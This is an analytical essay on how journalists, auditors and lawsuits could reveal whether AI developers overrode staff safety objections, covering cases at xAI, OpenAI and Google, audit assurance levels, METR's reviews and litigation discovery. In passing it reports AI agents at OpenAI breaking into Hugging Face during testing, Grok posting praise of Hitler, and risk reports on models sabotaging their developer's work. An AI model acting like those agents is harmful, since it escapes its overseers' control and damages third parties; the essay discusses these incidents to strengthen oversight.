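Devin Kim was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. His account consists of allegations in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in a California court on 9 June 2026.

Kim says that around July 2025 his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted building guardrails into the forthcoming Grok 4 model, against advice from Kim and others. On 8 July, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Musk announced the release of Grok 4 the next day. Kim blames the posts on clumsy instructions meant to offset a bias in the model, and says he had warned Ba that the model treated racial groups differently. xAI apologised at the time and blamed "deprecated code" and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express.

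Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. He says he confirmed that the latest model discriminated against some racial groups, sent a report to the legal department in August and updated Musk on the project on 12 September. Ba fired him three days later, in the week Kim had planned to present his work to the company's leaders. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined the dismissal meeting by phone and objected. Kim says Hendrycks later told him that Ba had kept changing his reason for the dismissal.

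Even if all of this is true, it doesn't quite show that xAI overrode a safety objection to Grok 4. Kim says he advised guardrails, which could count as an objection to the terms of the release, but he doesn't say he asked anyone to delay it. At the time he led the team that built research tools and was studying Grok's biases as a project, so it is debatable whether assessing risk was part of his job. He also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. If Musk approved the launch without hearing Kim's advice, the objection reached only the level below him.

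Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented Grok Code 1, which xAI was releasing around August 2025, to avoid tests that European law required. He says this continued until Musk intervened. If true, this was an attempt to bypass compulsory tests, which is more serious than rejecting advice.

Kim names people and dates, so xAI can check his claims and contradict any that are false. He is also suing for damages, and claims that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He filed three days before the planned stock market listing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, when publicity would hurt most. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately commented. It also reports that the non-profit Center for AI Safety had made Kim its president the week before. Hendrycks co-founded the center, so Kim's most important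 witness is not independent of him. None of this makes the allegations false, but so far only Kim's side has given an account.

### The launch of "adult mode" that never happened

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults from December. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence, and the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February.

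OpenAI told Beiermeister it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement that appears in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI denied that the firing was connected to the concerns she had raised, which Sayidali and colleagues say included child safety. The Journal's account of the firing rests on unnamed sources, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

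Like Beiermeister, OpenAI's advisory board on well-being opposed the feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the board was unanimous, and that the company's age checks mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have let millions of them through.

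OpenAI postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, so there was no release and no override. In February, an outsider would have seen that an executive had objected, that OpenAI had fired her and that the launch was still planned, and could easily have concluded that OpenAI had overridden her. Objections from safety staff may not have stopped the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the decisive objection may have come from investors, who saw a large risk to the company's reputation and little profit.

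The dispute over Beiermeister's dismissal is separate. OpenAI could have fired her for opposing a product that it later dropped, or for a real but unrelated offence. The evidence is in personnel records and the account of a colleague whom the press has not named, so outsiders can see little of it.

### The OpenAI emails about unmonitored tests

The last case concerns testing rather than a release. On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They did so months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Straits Times ran the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), and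 DT Next also carried it.

The Times's reporters saw messages in which the employees raised the problem. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but the article reports no denial of the exchange. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit could affect which stories the Times pursues, but OpenAI could easily expose an invented email.

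The employees were objecting to how OpenAI ran its tests, so this was not an override in the sense used here. It is still the clearest evidence among the five cases of what executives knew, because they answered the warning and gave the release schedule as their reason. The harm also came before any release. A developer could heed every objection to its launches and still ignore warnings about models it is only testing.

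### Where each case falls short

| Case | Safety objection | Competent, informed objector | Decision-maker knew | Released with the objection unresolved | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Yes | Yes | Yes if Gennai decided, unclear if senior leaders did | Probably | Under three weeks from launch |
| GPT-4o | Complaints about time, but no known request to wait | Probably | Leaders knew time was short | Unclear, for lack of a known objection | Two months from launch |
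| Grok 4 (alleged) | Advice to add guardrails | Debatable | Ba did, Musk may not have | Alleged | Eleven months from launch |
| Adult mode | Yes | Probably | Probably | No, OpenAI shelved it | About a month from the dismissal |
| OpenAI emails | To testing, not a release | Unclear, as their jobs are unknown | Yes | Does not apply | Several months from the emails |

### How journalists corroborate a leak

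A reporter who hears about an override first has to work out whether the source could have seen it. A tester may know what she wrote in her memo but have heard only second-hand how the chief executive reacted. The reporter then looks for someone else with direct knowledge, asks for documents, and gives the company a chance to correct the specific claims.

Readers can check some of this by seeing what evidence supports each claim. The Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft for its 2023 article, but its claim that Gennai altered the reviewers' document relies on two people. The employees' accounts of a general rush don't make those two more reliable about that edit.

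Leaked documents help because they don't depend on a source's memory, and an employer can usually tell if one is fake. But the source chooses which ones to hand over. An employee might share the email asking for a delay and leave out her later one accepting the fix. Leaked documents are therefore better evidence that someone objected than that the objection was still unresolved at launch.

The company's answer can be the most useful evidence. In the Bard case, Gennai accepted that she had changed the analysis and disputed only what she had changed and why. She gave a consistent account to a third outlet, Business Insider, in *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). A statement that the company takes safety seriously, like OpenAI's in September 2026, is no more informative than a routine denial.

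The Times and Bloomberg both reported that Gennai had overruled or altered the Bard evaluation, but their sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether both reports rely on the same people. The number of articles repeating the claim is an even less reliable guide to how many sources support it, since newspapers reprint each other's stories.

### Why resignations seldom reveal an override

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly agreed with parts of the post (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

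Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), but he feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. He had no obvious motive to protect Anthropic, since he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. However, he had worked there for only four months and may not have seen much of how it makes release decisions.

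Someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe has a reason to quit whether or not an executive has overruled them. Such a resignation is therefore about as likely at a company that respects objections as at one that doesn't, and it should hardly change an outsider's estimate of whether the company overrides them. The timing of a resignation can also mislead. Jan Leike left OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch, but his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" was about the company's culture and processes in general, and the team he co-led worked on the dangers of far more advanced systems.

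David Robinson probably knew more about individual launches than either of them, because he oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches. When he quit in the autumn of 2026, he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he criticized the company's whole approach, including its habit of strengthening safeguards after problems emerge. His criticism makes it more plausible that staff objected to some of those 12 launches, but it doesn't identify a specific objection. To do that, a former employee would have to name the model, say who asked for a delay and when, and explain what happened next.

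General warnings from current staff have the same limitation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November. CoinGape's summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*, reports that some researchers wanted to restrict access to the models while others wanted to stop training. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The companies had not released the models, so they could not yet have overridden objections to a release. The report may become more useful if either company launches one of these models, because journalists will already know that some staff were worried beforehand and can ask whether they changed their minds, and why.

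### Which overrides leak

Three of the five cases come from OpenAI, one each from Google and xAI, and none from Anthropic or Meta. Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake, because the number of leaks depends on both how many overrides there were and how likely each one was to leak. A company with ten overrides and a 10% chance of a leak from each would average one leak, as would a company with two overrides and a 50% chance.

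The absence of publicly known overrides isn't very reassuring. Suppose a company overrode three objections and each had an independent 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that none did is 0.8³, or about 51%.

Employees are probably more likely to speak out at some companies than at others. Nolan observes that Anthropic has largely avoided public rebukes from departing researchers, while OpenAI has received most of them. Anthropic may treat objections better. But Coxon described its staff as believing that no rival would act as responsibly, which would give them a reason not to damage the company by talking to a reporter. OpenAI has also had more press attention, especially since July, so its employees may find it easier to reach a journalist who already knows the background.

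The number of people who know about an objection probably matters even more. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number who know:

| People who know | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 300 | 95% |

Colleagues influence each other, so the real chances would be different, but an objection is still more likely to leak when more people have seen it. Thousands of Google employees saw the plea not to launch Bard, while a biosecurity lead's memo to the chief executive might have only four readers. The objections that leak therefore tend to be ones that many staff shared, and the most sensitive ones may be the least likely to come out.

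Reporters also choose stories that readers can follow. A chatbot that praises Hitler or has sexual conversations with teenagers makes a better headline than an argument over how many volunteers a virology trial needs. A source might also have to reveal dangerous details to explain the virology. A disaster can make an old warning newsworthy, as the attack on Hugging Face did for the OpenAI emails. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, the two employees might never have contacted the Times, and the Times might not have been interested.

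The people who talk aren't typical employees. They include staff who have lost their jobs, staff who have another job lined up and those who can afford to lose money. Contractors and people who depend on unvested equity or a work visa have more to lose by talking. Recent launches will also be underrepresented because leaks take time. Kim's account of Grok 4 took eleven months to become public, and by the start of December 2026 GPT-6 Astra had been out for only three months.

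### Mistaken leavers and silenced staff

Companies can reasonably object that employees who speak out may be wrong. Google staff told Bloomberg that the company had separated its AI teams so much that ordinary employees struggled to get a full view of the work. Someone who has lost her job also understandably tends to attribute it to a disagreement with her boss, and if she sues, she could gain a lot of money by showing that the two are connected.

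Employees with accurate information may stay silent because they have seen what happened to others. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information. They called this a pretext for punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Balesni wrote that the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

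Outsiders can't tell who is right about the three dismissals, but the dismissals discourage colleagues from speaking out either way. An employee who tells a reporter about an override will almost always have to reveal sensitive information, so even a fair rule against disclosing it, fairly enforced, discourages her. Sayidali and colleagues make a similar point about Beiermeister. They argue that everyone who remains at the company takes such a firing as a warning, because almost nobody can prove it was retaliation.

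The two arguments weaken different evidence, so they don't cancel out. If former employees are sometimes mistaken, a report is less convincing, and if staff are afraid to speak, a lack of reports is less reassuring. In the earlier invented example, where 20% of releases involve an override, a report raised the probability of one to 71% and a quiet year lowered it to 15%. Suppose instead that false reports are twice as common, at 6%, and that fear halves the share of overrides that surface, to 15%. A report then raises the probability only to 38%, and a quiet year lowers it only to 18%.

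Outsiders can judge an account better by looking for parts that don't depend on the speaker's motives, such as a dated email or an admission that weakens the speaker's own case. Coxon made such an admission when he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, as did the preparedness team member who conceded that the GPT-4o tests had been squeezed. Kim's claim that Hendrycks protested during the dismissal meeting is useful because Ba was there too, so lawyers can question all three men about it under oath if the case reaches that stage.

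## What an independent auditor can find out

Employees who know about an override risk their jobs by describing it, and outsiders often can't check their accounts. An independent auditor could help with both problems by talking to staff in confidence and comparing their accounts with the company's records. She can then publish a conclusion without revealing sensitive documents, such as a memo describing a hole in the safeguards. How much she finds out depends on what the developer lets her see.

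*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing leading developers. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if developers adopted the plan. But the plan would also limit how much an auditor may earn from any one client.

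### Four levels of assurance

The plan grades audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can have in the result. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see of a release decision | What she could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, signed company statements, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
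| AAL-2 | Months | Release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | Anything outside her sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any decision, all relevant staff, continuous access to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
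| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, for several separately chosen teams that can inspect at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing reviews reached AAL-1, where auditors mostly take the company's word. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Neither level was feasible yet, but they thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

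The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for finding overrides, because at AAL-2 the auditor gets decision records and can interview staff from many teams. Even months of testing a model may not reveal that somebody wanted to delay it. A dated email can show that the chief executive knew of an objection, and an interview can reveal an objection made by phone. Brundage and colleagues add that to decide how far to trust a document, an auditor needs to know who wrote it and under what incentives.

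An auditor also has to ask specifically whether leadership overrode the safety team. One of the researchers' sample conclusions for an AAL-2 audit is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". At OpenAI, leadership is allowed to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so an auditor could truthfully write that sentence even if leadership had overridden the group.

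### An audit that looks for overrides

An audit for overrides could combine several of the plan's elements. In the invented example given earlier, the biosecurity lead wrote to her chief executive on 20 February that a release should wait six weeks, but the model launched on 1 March.

The auditor starts by listing every release in the period, including previews for business partners, versions built for single customers and any major loosening of safeguards after launch. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor studies the best-behaved product and misses a riskier one. She should therefore check the list against records that the safety team didn't compile, such as customer bills. Any model in those records that never had a safety review is a bypass.

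Ideally, the auditor examines every release on the list. If a developer made 20 releases in a year and overrode objections to two of them, an auditor who picked five at random would have only a 45% chance of including at least one of those two.

For each release, the auditor then requests the test reports, checklists, approval emails, minutes and escalation threads, and arranges them by date. In the invented case, the memo shows that the objection was made, and the chief executive's reply proves that he read it. If a company withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may. An auditor who has seen a checklist with a missing attachment knows, as ordinary readers would not, that the attachment existed.

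The auditor then interviews people without managers or company lawyers in the room. She should choose whom to see, and should include contractors and people who have left, provided the company releases them from their confidentiality agreements for the audit. She can ask everyone whether they thought any release should wait, whom they told, what would have satisfied them, and whether it happened. Asking about a whole year of releases makes it harder for the company to work out who objected to a particular release.

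The auditor then checks the interviews against the records. If someone requested a delay in a memo but recalls no dispute, a later fix may have satisfied them. If a tester describes an objection that appears in no document, the auditor needs to find out whether the person who approved the launch knew about it. She may have to report that somebody objected but that she couldn't establish who knew.

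The company gets a fixed period, say two weeks, to correct errors in a draft that names no interviewees. The company might show that engineers strengthened the safeguards on 26 February. The auditor would then go back to the biosecurity lead, who had asked for better tests and may not think stronger safeguards meet that request. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record, so that readers can see what the company disputed.

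Finally, the auditor publishes a finding in words that both sides agreed on before the audit began. It might read: "We examined all 14 releases from January to June. In two of them, the person who approved the release knew of an unresolved safety objection." They agree on the wording early because a company that has already seen a bad result has a strong incentive to try to soften it. Below AAL-4, an auditor who finds no overrides can report that she found none, and should add how many people she interviewed, but she can't write that there were none.

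### How many interviews are enough

Suppose 60 people worked on a release, 6 of them know about an override, and the auditor interviews 10 of the 60 at random. The chance that her first interviewee doesn't know is 54/60, the chance that the second doesn't either is 53/59, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 32% chance that she misses all six, so she has a 68% chance of interviewing at least one.

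Reaching someone who knows isn't enough if that person stays quiet. Suppose each of the six would mention the override only half the time, independently of the others. The auditor has a 42% chance of reaching exactly one of them, a 21% chance of reaching two and a 5% chance of reaching more. The chance that she hears nothing is therefore about:

0.317 + (0.423 × 1/2) + (0.207 × 1/4) + 0.006 = 0.587

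Detection falls to 41%.

She can do much better by using the records to choose whom to interview. Suppose the emails and minutes name 12 people who took part in the decision, including 5 of the 6 people who know. If she interviews 10 of those 12, she will reach at least 3 people who know.

| Whom the auditor interviews | Everyone who knows would speak | Each would speak half the time | Each would speak one time in ten |
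|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 60 at random | 68% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 of the 60 at random | 92% | 67% | 18% |
| 10 of the 12 named in the records | 100% | 94% | 35% |
| All 60 | 100% | 98% | 47% |

Ten targeted interviews are better than 20 random ones in every column. But if staff are very frightened, even an auditor who interviews all 60 finds the override less than half the time, so confidentiality and legal protection can matter more than the number of interviews. Staff may also share the same fear. If one dismissal has scared everybody, and it is equally likely that all six would talk or that none would, an auditor who does ten targeted interviews finds the override only 50% of the time.

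An auditor who chooses interviewees only from the company's records will miss any objector whose name the company kept out of them. An auditor with time for ten interviews might therefore choose seven or eight people from the records and the rest at random.

These figures also determine how reassuring a clean audit is. In the earlier example, 20% of releases involved an override, and a year without any report lowered the probability only to 15%. If the auditor never reports an override that didn't happen, a clean result from random interviews with half-willing staff lowers it only to 13%, while a clean result from targeted interviews lowers it to 1.5%.

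### What Anthropic's reviewers have seen

The closest thing to a series of real audits is the work on Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the drafts with and without redactions, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

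In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), Anthropic supplied five passages that it cut from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of its own internal review. Staff disagreement might appear in an internal review, but METR's job was to judge the risk argument, not to find out whether anyone at Anthropic had objected to a release.

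METR was willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Part of the case rested on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the company had got wrong.

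Anthropic also informally told METR how much employees used its internal reporting system, according to AIWI, the whistleblower initiative that surveyed staff at AI developers. AIWI wants companies to regularly track figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation.

Most of these reviews were voluntary. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August 2026 report.

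When a review under the policy happens, the terms are fairly generous. The reviewer receives a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. But the chief executive has already decided by then, and the policy doesn't entitle the reviewer to see the staff comments, where an objection is most likely to appear.

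Anthropic also promises to have a third party check, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the company collected staff comments and passed them to the board. However, the policy limits the check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and a chief executive can override an objection without breaking the procedure. Anthropic could make the check much more useful by asking the reviewer to count the comments that called for a delay and report what happened to each.

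### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three investigators work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of the terms. Two of the investigators were METR employees, and the third was a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

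The return visits improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set, and they reviewed about 1,300 records in all. To test whether the set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the records of the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor looking for overrides could similarly draw approval emails at random and check whether the matching safety reviews exist.

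OpenAI kept considerable control over what METR published. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but the company could remove any other non-public information. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It also commented on the draft, after which METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions, which gives readers some idea of whether the missing material matters.

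The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admitted that this conflict, which most auditors would leave unmentioned, influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

Despite METR's access, the scope was limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI about the models, their instructions and their behaviour, including one added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, and none of the questions concerned what staff had told executives. METR's team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. One of them may have known about the emails in which two employees had warned executives about unmonitored tests, but asking about such warnings was not part of the team's job.

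A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash in the US, with a law requiring this if developers refuse. METR worried about discouraging future invitations, which supports the commenter's argument because investigators with a legal right of entry wouldn't need to be invited.

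METR itself has asked for less. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious cases. These measures would help outsiders understand accidents, but like incident reporting, they would miss most overrides.

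### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise through its November agreements with four outside organisations. These assessors have more time than an AAL-1 auditor, but they seem to fall short of AAL-2 for finding overrides because their access to staff and Slack messages is limited.

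The limits on publication make this worse. If Apollo Research, one of the four, reported that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, readers would at least know that somebody had asked, which they couldn't tell from ordinary silence. But they might not learn what the question was.

The status of Anthropic's pledge is less clear. The company agreed to let METR review three incidents involving its models, but a review of past incidents is not a continuing presence, and the terms on which evaluators would work inside Anthropic are not publicly known.

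On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that appointed an auditor with very little access would face no legal penalty. It is unclear whether any company has appointed an auditor because of the accord. To find out whether a company overrode its safety team's objections, an auditor would need to see release decisions and interview the people who advised on them.

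### Would the audit laws reach an overruled objection?

Illinois has gone further than California or the White House by passing SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about overrides will depend on the standard that auditors apply. If auditors check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, they will find skipped tests and missing reviews, which would expose many bypasses. But an override would pass the audit, because none of the leading developers' frameworks appears to forbid one.

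A compliance audit could still reveal overrides if the framework required the company to record every safety objection and how it responded, because the auditor would have to examine those records. A legislature could impose this requirement in a sentence or two, without taking a position on whether executives should overrule their staff.

California's registry of auditors can help outsiders judge who is offering to audit AI companies, but a registered auditor still needs a developer to give her access, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to do so.

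The audits in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would cover AI systems that help build new models, so even a thorough audit might not examine the decision to release a chatbot. The bill might also block the Illinois audits before they start, unless the law requiring them is among the more protective state laws that Representative Trahan says would remain in force.

### Who pays the auditor and who controls the report

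An auditor whose client pays her has a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues want a rule that her fee can't depend on the result, but they accept that this isn't enough, because she may still hope for another contract. They say that before the 2008 crisis, competition for clients led financial auditors to give approval without real scrutiny.

Other industries often treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of her firm's income. This limit would be hard to apply to AI because there are so few leading developers. A firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also work for smaller AI companies.

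Declining payment, as METR does, removes one source of pressure, but a non-profit that depends on access can still be pressured by the risk of losing it. The field is also tiny. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety assessment of leading AI systems, with 21 to 50 of them at METR. Many of the best-qualified people hold shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

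Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund auditors so that their income doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from a fund run by a regulator or from an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. For making overrides public, a levy or a regulator's fund looks better than an insurer, which might be satisfied with a private answer and have no interest in publishing it.

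Whoever pays, the developer shouldn't be able to shop around for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's policy makes this harder by letting the trust approve outside reviewers. Brundage and colleagues also propose an official body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the accreditation of a firm that missed something obvious.

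Control over publication can matter as much as money. The Office of Rep. Casar released a letter in which members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it would publish METR's findings on the three incidents in full, and by what date. They also complained that the company had been unwilling to give them information they requested. If members of Congress have to ask the company for the reviewer's findings, the public is unlikely to see any that the company would rather withhold.

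Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. A finding about overrides should cause fewer disputes than most, because a count such as "two of 14 releases" reveals no trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon. A developer could agree in the contract to let the auditor publish the count, whatever it is, and still keep the right to redact the rest of the report.

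## What lawsuits bring to light

A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over decision records that it could refuse to show an auditor. During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that holds something back.

However, discovery is designed to help a litigant in a particular dispute. Under the federal rules, a party can demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defence in the case and worth the cost of producing. The party has no duty to make that material public, and a judge can forbid it from doing so. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained through discovery in a suit against it.

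### How a memo reaches the public

Take the invented biosecurity lead again, who wrote to her chief executive that a release should wait six weeks. Suppose that a year after the launch, a family sues the company because the model helped someone make a virus that injured their daughter. The family doesn't know about the memo. It becomes public only if it gets through six stages:

| Stage | What has to happen | How the memo can drop out |
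|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The judge lets the case go ahead | The judge dismisses it or sends it to private arbitration |
| Search | The company looks for objections to the release and finds the memo | The agreed search terms miss it, or the company deleted it before it had reason to expect a lawsuit |
| Privilege | The company has to hand the memo over | The company shows that she wrote it to get legal advice |
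| Survival | The case continues until the family can use the memo in court | The company settles |
| Use | The family's lawyers attach it to a motion or show it to the jury | They have better evidence, or the judge excludes it |
| Unsealing | The judge lets the public read it | The company persuades the judge that it contains trade secrets or dangerous details |

If the memo had a 70% chance of getting through each of the six stages, it would have a 12% chance of getting through all of them (0.7⁶). The 70% is an invented figure. Most overrides would not lead to a lawsuit at all, because nobody could show that the release had injured them.

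The family's lawyers might read the memo long before anyone else. Companies usually hand over sensitive documents under a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts use them for the case but forbids them to show anyone else. A company can mark thousands of documents confidential at once, and many stay that way because nobody challenges the label.

The public has a stronger right to see a document once a party relies on it in court. In California's federal courts, a company generally needs "compelling reasons" to seal a document attached to a motion about the substance of the case, but only "good cause" if the motion is about a side issue, such as a discovery dispute. Whether the public sees the memo could therefore depend on which motion the family's lawyers attach it to.

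Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't cover a safety memo merely because the author copied in a lawyer. The privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it, so the family's lawyers could still ask the biosecurity lead under oath whether her tests were adequate.

A settlement can end a lawsuit at any point. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by families who said that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children. In one of them, from Florida, a judge had already refused to dismiss most of the claims. A trial might have made internal warnings public, if there were any.

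### Musk's case against OpenAI

The most revealing lawsuit so far is Elon Musk's against OpenAI, which he co-founded and gave $38 million. He left its board in 2018, and in August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists his claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He argued that they had turned a non-profit into a business to enrich themselves, and that Microsoft, a major investor, had helped.

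Safety was relevant partly because Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's founding charter required the company to prioritise it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The lawyers also wanted to use the events of November 2023, when the board fired Altman for not being candid with it and took him back within days. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* records that in February 2026 the two sides were still disputing what the jury would see on both subjects.

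The trial opened in Oakland in late April, and on 6 May the court played a recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays the exchange from The Verge and does not name the model.

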